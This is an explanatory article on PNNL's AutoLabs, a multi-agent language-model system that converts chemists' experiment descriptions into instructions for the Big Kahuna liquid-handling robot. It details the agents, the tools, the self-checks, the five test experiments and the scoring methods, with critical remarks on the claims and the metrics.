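# AutoLabs: PNNL's AI agent that turns experimental goals into instructions for a lab robot

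## What AutoLabs is and the problem it addresses

AutoLabs is a computer program that turns a chemist's written description of an experiment into instructions for a laboratory robot. Four researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington, developed it for one machine, an automated chemistry workstation called Big Kahuna. The user types in ordinary English what to mix, in what amounts and under what conditions. AutoLabs asks about anything unclear, works out how much of each chemical goes into each vial, and produces a file that the robot's software can load and run.

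AutoLabs runs on language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions and draft instructions. An agent is a language model that has instructions, and sometimes tools, for carrying out a task in several steps. The tools in AutoLabs are short Python functions that do chemical arithmetic, such as converting the weight of a liquid into a volume. One supervisor agent talks to the user and hands parts of the work to five specialised sub-agents. For these agents, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and o3-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Both models were old by the time the work appeared in a journal.

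### The announcement, the team and the funding

*AutoLabs*, a preprint by Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025), described the system on September 30, 2025, and linked to its code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. PNNL's official announcement, *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), followed on June 25, 2026, the day the team's paper appeared in the journal *Scientific Reports*.

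The journal version of *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) kept the preprint's title and headline scores but made more modest claims. The team claimed "near-expert procedural accuracy" in the preprint, but in the journal they wrote only that the output approaches expert-written procedures on their own benchmark. They also claimed in the preprint that the system's ability to design experiments extends beyond Big Kahuna, the only machine on which they tested it. In the journal they wrote that the design could be adapted to other liquid-handling robots, such as those of Opentrons and Tecan, but presented the results as a case study of Big Kahuna. PNNL's release, published the same day as the journal version, still quotes the lead author making the broader claim, although the tests can support only the narrower one.

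Gihan Panapitiya, a data scientist, had the idea, led the project and worked on how the agents are arranged. Emily Saldanha managed the project and helped build the agents and the scoring methods. Olivia Hess helped program what the agents can do. Heather Job, a systems engineer who runs Big Kahuna at PNNL and trains other people to use it, designed the test experiments and supplied the knowledge of the robot. All four also served as test users, Job as the expert and the others as non-experts.

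PNNL funded AutoLabs internally. Panapitiya and colleagues credit a PNNL investment in generative AI for science, energy and security. That investment is part of the Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, through which national laboratories fund research of their own choosing. Two PNNL centres, one for AI and one for continuum computing, gave further support. The team declared no competing interests, and neither the robot's maker nor OpenAI is listed as a funder.

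### Big Kahuna and what PNNL does with it

Unchained Labs, a Californian company, makes Big Kahuna and sells it as a configurable system. The company's product page, *Big Kahuna*, presents it as an automated liquid handler for high-throughput work, which means running many small experiments side by side. Unchained Labs' *Big Kahuna Process chemistry* (2018) shows one layout, for screening chemical reactions. The deck carries a gripper that moves vials and plates, a balance, powder-dispensing tools, a liquid dispenser, a vortexing station that shakes the vials, stations that heat, cool and stir, and a station that caps and uncaps vials. The machine can also work in an inert atmosphere, which matters for chemicals that react with air.

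The vials stand in a plate with lettered rows and numbered columns, so A1 is the first vial of the first row. In their instructions to the agents, Panapitiya and colleagues allow four plate layouts: 96 vials of 1.2 mL, 48 of 2 mL, 24 of either 4 or 8 mL, and 8 of 20 mL. The choice of vial therefore determines how many mixtures fit on a plate.

PNNL uses the robot mainly to study battery materials. The laboratory has two robotic platforms for this research, one in a nitrogen-flushed box and the other in an argon glove box for the most sensitive work. PNNL's flyer on them, *Accelerated Materials Discovery and Development with High-throughput Experimentation* (2021), lists working ranges of 1 mg to 25 g for powders, 10 µL to 10 mL for liquids, and −20 to 180 °C for temperature. The flyer does not name the make, but its equipment list closely matches the maker's description of Big Kahuna, so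 it very probably describes the same kind of machine.

*An integrated high-throughput robotic platform and active learning approach for accelerated discovery* (Noh, Doan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team from PNNL and Argonne National Laboratory, including Job, used the Big Kahuna robot to look for better liquids for redox flow batteries. These batteries store energy in dissolved chemicals that pumps move from outside tanks through the cell. A given volume of liquid can hold more energy when more of the active compound dissolves in it. The team wanted to know how much of one such compound, 2,1,3-benzothiadiazole, would dissolve in different organic solvents and two-solvent mixtures.

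Each batch filled 42 places on a 48-vial plate, 40 with test mixtures and two with control samples. The robot dispensed the powder, added the solvents, capped the vials, shook and stirred them, held them at a fixed temperature for eight hours and drew off samples for analysis. The only manual step was carrying the sample tubes to the nuclear magnetic resonance instrument that measured the concentrations. A batch took about 27 hours, or 39 minutes per sample, which is more than 13 times as fast as the roughly 525 minutes per sample a person needs when handling samples one at a time.

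On its page about the equipment, PNNL also reports more than 200 experiments a day, where researchers used to manage "only a handful". In the AutoLabs announcement, it says automation lets researchers do 5 to 10 times more experiments than would be practical by hand. The figures differ partly because they count different things. All these figures compare a robot with manual work, and none measures the effect of AutoLabs. This is easy to miss in the announcement because the 5-to-10-fold figure appears in the same paragraph that introduces AutoLabs.

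### Why setting up a run is slow

The robot is fast, but it can't start until someone has described the whole run to it. Noh and colleagues programmed theirs in Library Studio, design software from Unchained Labs, and their methods section gives a good idea of what such a description involves.

The aim of one batch is to find out how much of a compound dissolves in each of 40 solvent mixtures. A chemist could say that in one sentence, but the robot needs an amount and a vial for every dose. Each of the 40 mixtures takes a powder and two solvents, and each of the two controls takes a powder and one solvent, which makes 124 doses. The powder has to go in before the liquids, and the caps have to go on straight after the solvents, which would otherwise evaporate. The robot then shakes the vials at 1,000 revolutions per minute and stirs them at 500 for one to three hours, then leaves them at 20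 °C for eight hours. To take samples, it removes the caps and transfers 30 µL from each vial, drawing slowly to avoid sucking up undissolved crystals.

Some of these details are chemistry that the scientist knows, such as that the solvents evaporate or that the mixture needs eight hours to settle. Others concern the machine, such as which vials fit which plate and which device can dispense a powder. Some steps require both kinds of knowledge. In AutoLabs's command set, setting a temperature and waiting are separate actions, which a person who has never programmed the machine has no reason to expect. A chemist's "heat to 60 degrees overnight" has to become a temperature step followed by a delay of a stated number of minutes.

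At PNNL, Job's role was to meet with the scientist and work such things out. According to the laboratory, both sides need an equal understanding of the experiment's goals, but their expertise does not necessarily overlap, and the back-and-forth "can take weeks". The robots come with software, but Job says that for someone without much training "it can take a really long time to translate" an intention into the robot's operations.

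The claim that setup takes weeks comes from PNNL. The announcement does not record how long past runs took to set up, or separate hours of work from days spent waiting for a meeting or an answer. Unchained Labs' *Big Kahuna Small molecule preformulation* (2021) promises that users can "design complex experiments quickly" with the company's LEA software. A sales leaflet is weak evidence, but both accounts could be true, because a trained operator may work quickly with software that an occasional user finds difficult. If so, the delay comes mostly from the shortage of people who know both the chemistry and the machine, and the trials with users should be used to judge how far AutoLabs lets a chemist manage with less of the engineer's time.

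AutoLabs's only task is to turn a description in English into a correct hardware file, which Big Kahuna's built-in control software needs for each run. The hardware file is a text file in XML, a format that puts every piece of information in a labelled field. Panapitiya and colleagues found that the files from earlier runs had three main parts: the chemicals, the instrument settings and the steps of the experiment. Programming a robot's movements is a different and larger problem, which AutoLabs does not address. In a release of August 5, 2026 on its wider work in robotics, PNNL (2026) says that as recently as five years ago engineers had to program every movement of a laboratory robot, and could need months or even years to get a whole system working.

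### Translating an experiment and choosing one

PNNL's project page subtitles AutoLabs "A Step Toward Self-Driving Labs", and the journal paper opens with the same idea. Panapitiya and colleagues describe a full self-driving laboratory as one that forms hypotheses, searches the literature, designs experiments, runs them on robots, monitors them, analyses the results and uses those results to adjust what comes next. AutoLabs covers only one part in the middle of this process. The scientist provides the experiment, and the program works out the steps. It does not read the measurements afterwards or propose the next experiment.

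AutoLabs' agents perhaps do more than translate a chemist's goals into robot instructions. Chemists leave out details, and the agents are instructed to fill them in from chemical knowledge, such as the size of the vials, the order of the steps, how long to stir, and whether to heat. A wrong choice can spoil a run, but these choices only concern how to carry out an experiment that a person has already chosen.

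In their solvent study, Noh and colleagues had to choose what to test from 22 single solvents and 2,079 mixtures of two, 2,101 candidates in all. In PNNL's *AI-Guided Experiments Speed Scientific Discovery* (2024), Yangang Liang, one of the study's leaders, called this number impractical even for the robot. The team therefore used Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for deciding what to test next. A model used the solubilities measured so far to predict the solubility in every untested mixture and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A formula then ranked the mixtures by their expected improvement on the best result so far. The robot tested the 40 that the method suggested, and the cycle repeated with the new measurements added to the model.

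The team first tried the method on 98 solvents they had already measured. It found the best one after 17 tests on average, compared with about 50 for random picking. They then ran three rounds on the remaining mixtures. After 218 measurements in total, about a tenth of the candidates, they had found 18 new mixtures that dissolved the compound to more than 6.20 moles per litre. The method processed numbers and produced a list of mixtures, without using a language model.

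Tamura, Job and colleagues later used a loop of this kind to make fluorenone derivatives, another ingredient of flow batteries (*Autonomous organic synthesis for redox flow batteries via flexible batch Bayesian optimization*, 2025). According to PNNL's *Autonomous Synthesis for Redox Flow Batteries* (2025), the software varied concentrations, reaction time and temperature over three rounds and found 11 sets of conditions with yields above 90 percent. Testing every option by a more traditional method would have taken around 15 years of continuous work.

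These loops choose which experiments to run, and AutoLabs works out how the robot should run them. After an optimiser picks 40 mixtures, somebody still has to tell the robot how to make them, which Noh and colleagues did in Library Studio. Most of that work probably falls on the first batch of a study, since later batches change the solvents but keep the procedure. A tool like AutoLabs should therefore help most when a scientist brings an experiment the robot has not run before, and least in the long, repetitive campaigns that optimisers are good at. This is still a guess, because the team has not connected AutoLabs to an optimiser.

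PNNL's August 2026 release describes ARCADIA, a shared software platform that is meant to link AI agents, robots and data across the laboratory and help with everything from hypotheses to analysis. It is part of a programme on which PNNL spends more than $5 million a year. AutoLabs may also take on more of the research process. Panapitiya told the trade magazine *R&D World* that the team was working on literature review, lasting memory, self-improvement and hypothesis generation (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). Hypothesis generation would let AutoLabs help choose experiments as well as carry out those chosen by scientists.

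## How a written request becomes a robot file

AutoLabs works in two stages, which PNNL describes on its project page. The agents first turn the scientist's description into a list of steps, and the system then turns that list into a configuration file for the robot. The first stage relies almost entirely on language models, and the second mostly on ordinary code.

In the simplest of the team's five test experiments, a chemist wants eight samples of known concentration for calibrating an analytical instrument. Each contains 5 to 50 mg of naphthalene and enough methanol to bring the volume to 10 mL. The chemist also asks AutoLabs to cap the vials and mix them by vortexing for 10 minutes, and says they need no heating. Panapitiya and colleagues worked out the correct procedure by hand and published it in the supplement to their preprint, along with the full text of the supervisor's instructions.

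### The supervisor and its instructions

The user sends messages through a web page, and the supervisor chooses which of the five sub-agents should handle each one. The team built this system with LangGraph, a framework for structuring AI programs as graphs. Each node does one job, such as calling a language model, running a tool or waiting for the user's answer, and the links between nodes determine what can happen next. The links can form loops, so a task can return to an agent that has already handled it.

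The supervisor gets its knowledge of Big Kahuna from a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the user's first message. In this prompt, which is about four printed pages long, Panapitiya and colleagues describe what the robot can do, how to write each step, which vials exist and how to handle common laboratory situations. Solids go into a vial before liquids, unless the liquid is water-based. Vials with volatile liquids should stay capped as much as possible, and every vial needs a cap before heating. If a step starts the stirrer or the vortexer, a later step must set the speed back to zero.

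The prompt also suggests an order of work. The agents should first confirm with the user that they have understood the experiment, then calculate the amounts, assign mixtures to vials and decide on processing such as heating or stirring. They should check with the user again before writing the final steps. Between these two checks, the agents decide how much to ask the user and how much to infer.

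The team seems to have written the prompt piece by piece, and some of the pieces conflict. The prompt lists four plate layouts near the top, with an order in capital letters to use no others. Further down, it lists seven vial sizes, including a 125 mL vial whose one-by-two plate is missing from the first list. One of the two examples of a timed experiment sets the timers after the vials have moved, and the other sets them before. A language model may follow either version without flagging the conflict, as a new employee who noticed it would.

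Some passages closely match the team's tests. One explains how to treat a "modifier" that comes as a percentage solution in a solvent, and the second test experiment describes its ethylene carbonate in nearly those words. The team probably added such rules after watching agents get these experiments wrong. That is a sensible way to improve a tool, but it means the tests partly measure how well the agents follow advice the team wrote with those tests in mind. The agents may do less well on kinds of requests the team has not yet seen.

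### Why there are several agents

AutoLabs began as a single agent. Panapitiya told Rock-Torcivia that the model tended to lose track of its original instructions as a conversation grew longer. A language model works from the whole conversation each time it answers, so a rule about vial sizes on the second page of the prompt can have less effect as the user and the model write more. The team therefore divided the work among sub-agents, each of which starts every task with its own instructions.

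The understand-and-refine agent goes over the request with the user and asks about anything ambiguous, such as the purity of a chemical or the concentration of a solution. The chemical calculations agent works out the amounts, and the vial arrangement agent decides what goes in each vial. The processing steps agent adds operations such as heating, stirring and waiting. The final steps agent puts all the steps in order and writes them in the format the code can read.

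The sub-agents all run on GPT-4o or o3-mini, and differ in their instructions and the tools they can use. PNNL's announcement describes them as "programmed with unique sets of expertise", which makes them sound more different than they are.

The agents also do not always keep to their assigned roles. According to Panapitiya and colleagues, they share a system prompt that includes the format for the final steps, so any of them may write those steps early. The team therefore had the process end as soon as any agent produces a complete list of final steps. In the tests, systems that used o3-mini for every agent called the final steps agent only once and tended to take shorter routes through the graph, while systems built on GPT-4o visited more agents before reaching an answer.

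### Working out the amounts

Chemists often describe a mixture in moles, molar concentrations or percentages, but Big Kahuna needs a weight in milligrams for each solid and a volume in microlitres for each liquid. Language models can do this arithmetic but sometimes make mistakes, so the team gave the calculations agent four Python functions.

In the formulas, *m* is mass in grams, *n* is amount in moles, *M* is molecular weight in grams per mole, and *ρ* is density in grams per millilitre. Chemical volumes are in millilitres.

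| What the tool calculates | Formula |
|---|---|
| Volume of a chemical from its mass | *V* = *m* / *ρ* |
| Volume of a chemical from its amount in moles | *V* = *n* × *M* / *ρ* |
| Molar concentration of a *p*% solution | *c* = 1000 × *ρ* × (*p* / 100) / *M* |
| Volumes of two chemicals that give a total concentration *C*, at a molar ratio *R*, in *L* litres of solution | *c*₁ = *C* / (*R* + 1) and *c*₂ = *R* × *C* / (*R* + 1), then *V* = *c* × *L* × *M* / *ρ* for each |

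The preprint's supplement has worked calculations using these formulas. In the third test experiment, each vial needs 0.5 millimoles of benzaldehyde. With a molecular weight of 106.12 g/mol and a density of 1.045 g/mL, that comes to 53.06 mg, or about 50.8 µL.

The same experiment uses a 28% solution of ammonia in water. A litre of the solution weighs 896 g, and 28% of that is 250.88 g of ammonia. Dividing by ammonia's molecular weight, 17.031, gives 14.73 moles per litre. To reach 3 moles per litre in a vial with a total volume of 1 mL, the robot has to add 3/14.73 of a millilitre, or about 204 µL.

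Panapitiya and colleagues mistakenly describe this tool as working with weight/volume percentages. A 28% weight/volume ammonia solution has 28 g of ammonia in every 100 mL, or 16.4 moles per litre, but the tool's formula takes 28% of the solution's weight. Suppliers normally state the strength of ammonia solution by weight, so the calculation suits the bottle on the shelf. The tool would give a wrong answer if a user entered a weight/volume percentage for a solution whose density differs from 1 g/mL.

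The tool for two chemicals is the most specialised. The team designed it for calculations like those in the fourth and fifth test experiments, in which an acid reacts with an alcohol. Suppose 2 mL of solution should have a combined concentration of 4 moles per litre, with half as many moles of alcohol as acid. The formula gives 2.67 moles per litre of acid and 1.33 of alcohol. If the chemicals are acetic acid and methanol, this requires 305.31 µL of the acid and 108.02 µL of methanol.

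The agent still has to choose the right function, give it the right inputs, and do any remaining arithmetic, such as the dilution of the ammonia. Access to the functions improved the amounts in some tests and made them worse in others, and agents that ran on o3-mini rarely used them.

The source of the functions' chemical data is also unclear. In the main text of the journal version, Panapitiya and colleagues write that the functions look up molecular weights in a curated database drawn from PubChem, a public collection of chemical data run by the US National Institutes of Health. In the Methods section, they write that the functions get molecular weights by querying a language model. The preprint has the same description in its Methods section and does not mention PubChem in its main text. The team may have added the database later and forgotten to update the Methods. However, the headline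 scores are the same in both versions, so the tests probably relied on the language model's figures.

This may not matter much for molecular weights, because those of common compounds appear many times in language models' training data. Density is more of a concern because all four functions need it and the PubChem database is only said to cover molecular weights. Even on the more favourable account, then, the densities come from a language model. An error in density changes the dose by about the same proportion, so if the model's figure for benzaldehyde is 5% too low, the robot will add about 5% too much.

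In the calibration experiment, the density hardly affects the result. The first sample contains 5 mg of naphthalene, which has a density of 1.14 g/mL and so takes up 4.39 µL. Subtracting this from 10 mL (10,000 µL) leaves 9,995.61 µL of methanol for the robot to add. The 50 mg sample needs 9,956.14 µL. A chemist at the bench would avoid this calculation by filling a flask up to the 10 mL line, but the robot has to be given the volume in advance.

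In the prompt, the team tells the agents to allow for the volume of all the other chemicals when they calculate how much solvent to add. The team's reference amounts follow this rule for naphthalene, but not for the salts in the second experiment or the benzoic acid in the fourth. For example, one vial in the fourth experiment gets a full 2 mL of liquid in addition to 651 mg of benzoic acid, which takes up roughly half a millilitre. An agent that followed the prompt would add less water than the reference procedure does, and the scoring would count the difference as an error.

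### Choosing vials and writing the steps

The vial arrangement agent first chooses the vial size. According to the prompt, a sample should fill between 10 and 80% of its vial. The robot can't automatically cap or uncap 1 mL, 1.2 mL or 125 mL vials, which rules them out for an experiment like this one.

A 10 mL sample is too big for an 8 mL vial and would fill only 8% of a 125 mL vial. It fills half of a 20 mL vial, which the robot can cap. The plate for these vials has two rows of four, so the eight samples fill one plate, from A1 to B4.

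The rule sometimes allows more than one vial size. In the second test experiment, each sample is 500 µL, which suits both a 2 mL and a 4 mL vial. The 4 mL vial seems to be the intended choice, because there are 24 samples and the team's reference layout matches the 24-vial plate. A chemist who had only 2 mL vials could reasonably use those instead.

The agent also tries to keep the number of steps low. If several vials need the same chemical, the robot should add it to all of them in one step, even when the amounts differ. In the calibration experiment, the robot therefore adds all eight amounts of naphthalene in one step.

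The processing steps agent then has to turn "vortexing for 10 minutes" into separate actions: setting a speed, waiting and setting the speed to zero. The robot can't start without a speed, but the chemist hasn't given one and the prompt contains only an upper limit of 1,000 revolutions per minute, so the agent has to ask the user or infer a suitable value. The team's reference procedure uses 500, though other speeds would probably mix a little naphthalene into methanol just as well.

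Every final step begins with "Add", which puts a chemical into vials, "Transfer", which moves something from one plate to another, or "Set", which changes a condition. The conditions are heating temperature, capping, uncapping, delay, stirring speed, vortexing speed and vial timers. The agents must use the exact terms given in the prompt, such as "HeatingTemp" instead of "heating". Each step names the plate and ends with a list in curly brackets that pairs every vial with an amount or a setting.

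With the team's reference amounts, the calibration experiment takes six steps. The first two have a different amount for each vial, and the other four have the same setting for all eight:

1. Add naphthalene (mg) to vials in Plate 1. {A1: 5, A2: 10, A3: 15, A4: 20, B1: 25, B2: 30, B3: 35, B4: 50}
2. Add methanol (µL) to vials in Plate 1. {A1: 9995.61, A2: 9991.23, A3: 9986.84, A4: 9982.46, B1: 9978.07, B2: 9973.68, B3: 9969.30, B4: 9956.14}
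3. Set Cap to 1, which means that the robot puts the caps on.
4. Set VortexRate to 500 revolutions per minute.
5. Set Delay to 10 minutes.
6. Set VortexRate to 0.

The agents must write out lists in full, without ellipses, and keep units outside the brackets in these steps. These rules make the output tedious to read, but they let a simple program extract each value without interpreting the text.

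Transfers need a slightly different list, in which each entry names a source vial, a destination vial and an amount. In the fourth test experiment, the chemist wants the finished samples diluted tenfold in a second plate, to a total volume of 1 mL, so each entry would move 100 µL from a vial in the first plate to one in the second. The agents label a transfer "uniform" if the amount is the same for every vial and "discrete" if it varies.

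The robot can also carry whole vials from one plate to another, which helps in studying how a reaction develops over time. In the fifth test experiment, vials with the same starting mixture spend 15 to 150 minutes at 80 °C. The steps set a timer for each vial, move the vials to the heated plate and start the timers. A later transfer step moves each vial back when its time runs out. The agents mark these steps with extra words in round brackets so that the code can distinguish them from liquid transfers.

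### How the self-checks work

A self-checks agent reviews the final steps before the user sees them. Panapitiya and colleagues added this stage because they found that the model could forget parts of the system prompt during a long conversation. Splitting the work among several agents had evidently not fully solved that problem.

The team built two versions. In the guided version, a language model goes through the steps seven times, looking for one type of problem each time and correcting what it finds. The checks cover:

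- efficiency, meaning that each chemical goes in with as few steps as possible;
- units, with solids in milligrams and liquids in microlitres;
- delays, which must be long enough for any heating, stirring or vortexing;
- plates, including whether the layout fits the vial size and the vial labels are consistent;
- solvents, both the choice of solvent and the calculation of its volume;
- transfers, which must have a clear source and destination;
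- additions, which must have the right structure and the right labels for powders and liquids.

For the calibration experiment, the plate check should confirm that 20 mL vials go in a two-by-four plate, and the delay check should find the 10-minute wait after the vortexer starts. None of the seven checks specifically covers capping or the choice of temperature or speed, even though missing heating, stirring and capping steps were among the recurring errors the team found when they read the agents' output.

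In the unguided version, the model receives the system prompt, the whole conversation and the final steps, and looks for all kinds of mistakes at once. It returns a decision on whether the steps need changing, an explanation of the problems and a corrected list. If it decides that changes are needed, it reviews the corrected list in the same way. The loop ends when the model finds nothing more to change, or after five passes.

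"Unguided" is a slightly misleading name, since the review prompt includes a list of common errors. Panapitiya described to Rock-Torcivia a checklist that the system can go through repeatedly, which fits the unguided version best. The unguided review always runs on o3-mini, even when the other agents run on GPT-4o, so it is harder to tell whether an improvement comes from the method or the model. In the tests, guided checks mostly improved the steps, while unguided checks mostly improved the amounts.

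Both versions use a language model to find errors in a language model's work. A few lines of ordinary code could test some of the rules, for example to detect a vortexing speed above the limit or a vial labelled C1 on a plate that has only rows A and B. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on written instructions instead of such tests. They chose this approach because it is flexible and quick to develop, and they accept that it does not guarantee that the steps will respect the robot's limits.

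### From the steps to the hardware file

The six steps specify how much methanol goes into each vial, but not which device should dispense it. The user chooses the device after the self-checks by attaching labels to each step. A language model suggests labels, using advice from engineers who know the instrument.

Solids have one basic label, "Powder". For liquids, the user chooses between a syringe pump, which the team recommends for water and liquids that mix, and a device called PDT, for liquids that don't mix. With PDT, the user must also select a tip, such as one that holds 1,000 µL or 10 mL. Other labels make the robot dispense with several tips at once, keep the tip above the liquid or alert an operator when a step needs attention.

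This part still requires some knowledge of the machine. A chemist who has never used Big Kahuna may not know when to keep the tip above the liquid, and will probably accept whatever the system suggests. The quality of those suggestions therefore matters, but the team's main scores cover only the steps and the chemical amounts.

Once the labels are in place, the system can write the hardware file. Panapitiya and colleagues wrote code that fills in the file's three parts by fixed rules, so the same inputs should always produce the same file.

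Other researchers have used language models for this job. In CLAIRify, for example, a language model fills in a template with the details of the experiment and then revises it several times. Panapitiya and colleagues point out that the result may still contain errors. Big Kahuna's files are also long, and language model providers charge by the amount of text, so generating a whole file this way would be expensive. AutoLabs instead has its agents write a short list of steps and uses ordinary code to produce the XML, which avoids most of the cost and removes many opportunities for mistakes.

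The team reports that rule-based code can generate the files with "perfect accuracy", although files for the most complex test experiment occasionally had problems loading. Language models supply some of the code's inputs. They identify the chemicals and parameters in the steps, count the plates, decide whether each chemical is a solid or a liquid, and provide properties such as molecular weight and density. These are easy questions for naphthalene and methanol, but a less familiar compound could give the models more trouble, and the code would copy a wrong density into the file without catching the error.

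The code can't check whether the procedure makes sense, either. If the agents left out the step that caps the vials in the calibration experiment, the file would probably still load, and the robot would shake eight open vials of methanol for 10 minutes. The team therefore requires a person to check the procedure before the robot runs it.

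## The five test experiments and how answers were scored

Panapitiya and colleagues used five experiments of increasing difficulty to test how well AutoLabs translates a request into robot instructions. The scores measure how closely the agents' output matches the team's reference procedures.

In the main tests, nobody helped the agents after the first message. Whenever they asked a question before producing their final steps, a script replied "Please use your best judgment and proceed", so they had to guess whatever the chemist had left out. The scripted replies made it practical to run each test many times, but the team acknowledges that this setup does not test how well the agents find out what they need to know.

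### What each experiment demands

Experiment 1 is the naphthalene calibration series, with eight vials and six steps. The other four are longer.

| No. | Experiment | Vials | Reference steps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calibration samples | 8 | 6 | Basic functions only |
| 2 | Electrolyte solutions | 24 | 11 | One ingredient comes already diluted |
| 3 | Imine synthesis | 48 | 17 | Many reactants, each with its own conversion |
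| 4 | Esterification on two plates | 24, plus 24 for diluted samples | 21 | Selected combinations, then a second plate |
| 5 | Timed esterification | 24 | 15 | Different heating times |

In Experiment 2, a chemist wants 24 electrolytes, the salt solutions that carry charge inside a battery. Six vials get 20 mg of lithium perchlorate and six get 20 mg of lithium tetrafluoroborate. The other twelve get lithium hexafluorophosphate, with 20 mg in six vials and 50 mg in the other six. Within each group of six, the concentration of an additive, ethylene carbonate, rises from 0 to 1% in steps of 0.2%. The solvent, propylene carbonate, makes up the rest of each vial's 500 µL. The robot then stirs the vials at 40 °C for 30 minutes.

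The difficulty is that the ethylene carbonate comes as a 1% stock solution in propylene carbonate. The volume of stock needed is the desired percentage divided by 1%, times 500 µL. A vial with 0.4% ethylene carbonate therefore needs 200 µL of stock and 300 µL of pure propylene carbonate, and a vial with 1% needs only stock.

Experiment 3 is a chemical synthesis. The chemist wants to make imines, compounds with a double bond between carbon and nitrogen, from benzaldehyde, ammonia and one of eight other reactants, such as 1-bromobutane. Each of the eight is run in duplicate at three concentrations of ammonia, which fills all 48 places on the plate. The agents have to convert millimoles into microlitres for nine reactants with different densities and molecular weights. At the highest ammonia concentration, the ammonia solution takes up 815 µL of the 1,000 µL in each vial, and the reactants leave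 only 48 to 70 µL for water, so a small conversion error could push the total over 1,000 µL.

Experiment 4 is an esterification, in which an acid reacts with an alcohol to form an ester. The chemist names three acids and four alcohols but wants only eight of the twelve possible pairs, each at three ratios. The concentrations of acid and alcohol must add up to 4 moles per litre at every ratio. Each vial also needs 100 µL of the catalyst, sulfuric acid, which comes as another stock solution. Benzoic acid, one of the three acids, is a solid, so the agents have to treat it differently from the other two.

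After half an hour at 80 °C, the vials cool to 25 °C. The robot then dilutes part of each sample in a second plate for high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which separates and measures the components of a liquid. The second plate needs its own capping, vortexing and waiting steps.

Experiment 5 has six fewer steps than Experiment 4, but the team describes it as the most complicated type of experiment that Big Kahuna runs. Acetic acid reacts with each of the four alcohols for six different lengths of time, so the procedure needs vial timers. The chemistry is simpler, and all four mixtures already appear in Experiment 4 with the same reference amounts, to the hundredth of a microlitre. Experiment 5 therefore mainly adds a test of timing rather than of chemical arithmetic.

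The reference procedures also include some steps the chemist never mentions. In Experiments 2, 3 and 5, the robot has to bring the heated plate back to 25 °C at the end, but the chemist asks for cooling only in Experiment 4. The system prompt has a rule about stopping the stirrer but none about turning down the heat, so an agent that followed both the request and the prompt exactly would still lose marks.

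### Matching the steps

The scoring program first reduces every step to an action, a parameter and a plate, leaving out amounts and setting values. "Add naphthalene (mg) to vials in Plate 1" becomes "Add, naphthalene, Plate 1", and a step that sets the vortexer to 500 revolutions per minute becomes "Set, VortexRate, Plate 1".

The program then pairs the agents' steps with the reference steps. Paired steps must have the same action and plate, but their parameters may differ slightly because agents don't always spell a chemical's name as the team did. The program measures the difference as a Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. It discourages any pairing with a distance above five. It looks for the set of pairs with the smallest total distance, using each step at most once.

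Some tolerance for misspellings is necessary, since the team's own list of steps for Experiment 2 contains "lithium tetrafluoroorate", with a letter missing. But ethanol and methanol also differ by only one letter, so under this rule, calibration samples made with ethanol instead of methanol would get full marks for both the steps and the amounts. A longer name for the right chemical could fail to match, because "aqueous ammonia" and "28% aqueous ammonia solution" differ by 13 characters. Agents are unlikely to replace a chemical that the user has named, so the first problem probably had little effect on scores. The second seems more likely to have lowered them.

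Once the program has its pairs, it calculates three numbers:

- Precision is the share of the agents' steps that match a reference step. Superfluous steps lower it.
- Recall is the share of the reference steps that the agents included. Missing steps lower it.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as twice the number of matches divided by the total number of steps in both lists. It runs from 0 to 1.

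Panapitiya and colleagues show a procedure for the imine synthesis in which the agents left out the stirring and the final cooling and added ammonia in more steps than necessary. Suppose, for example, that three of the 17 reference steps are missing (starting the stirrer, stopping it and cooling the plate) and that two addition steps are unnecessary. The robot would not stir any of the 48 reactions, but 14 of the agents' 16 steps would still match the reference. Precision would be 14/16 (0.88), recall 14/17 (0.82) and the F1 score 28/33 (0.85).

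Now suppose that the agents include all 17 steps but split the water into six more additions than necessary. The F1 score is 34/40, which is also 0.85. This procedure would waste some of the robot's time, but every vial would end up with the right contents and the right treatment. The two cases get the same F1 score because every step counts equally, no matter how much leaving it out would affect the experiment.

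Scores can take the consequences of errors into account. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for changes to biology protocols, weights each criterion by importance. *LabRobFail* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, includes skipped steps among its 11 types of failure and has a separate question about how severe each failure is.

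### Checking the settings

The scoring removes settings before matching steps, so a step that heated the imine reactions to 160 °C instead of 60 °C would still count as correct. In the journal version, the team added a separate check of four settings: temperature, delay, stirring speed and vortexing speed. For each setting, they report how often it was missing and, when present, its average difference from the reference value.

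The agents handled delays well when the chemist specified the length. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where this was the case, they omitted the delay in no more than about 3% of cases, and the errors were small. In the imine synthesis, the chemist says only that the samples should heat "overnight". The agents omitted that delay in 22% of cases, and when they included it, it differed from the reference by 340 minutes on average.

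Much of this apparently serious error may come from the vague length of a night rather than from any misunderstanding of the experiment. The reference counts a night as 480 minutes, or eight hours, so an agent that chose 12 hours would be off by 240 minutes, and one that chose 16 hours would be off by 480. The right response would have been to ask how long was meant, but the agents could not usefully do that in these tests.

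Cooling shows the same pattern. When the chemist didn't mention cooling, about half of the temperature settings were missing. Those reference procedures each have one heating step and one cooling step, so roughly this share would be missing if the agents almost always heated the plate and almost never cooled it. In Experiment 4, where the chemist asks for cooling to 25 °C, very few were missing.

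The check does not cover the vial timers. Experiment 5 is meant to compare reaction times, but none of the scores depends on whether its vials spend the right lengths of time at 80 °C.

Other teams include such values in their main scores. *ProtoAct* (2026), on turning written biology protocols into robot actions, scores the actions, their parameter values and their order separately. *PRISM* (2026), a study of protocols for an Opentrons robot, also reports an F1 score, but its criteria include the volume, source and destination of each liquid. The F1 scores for *PRISM* and AutoLabs therefore measure different things.

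### The order of the steps

The team measures order with Spearman's rank correlation, using only the steps that appear in both lists. If *n* is the number of matching steps and *d* is the difference between a step's positions in the two lists, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and −1 means that it is reversed.

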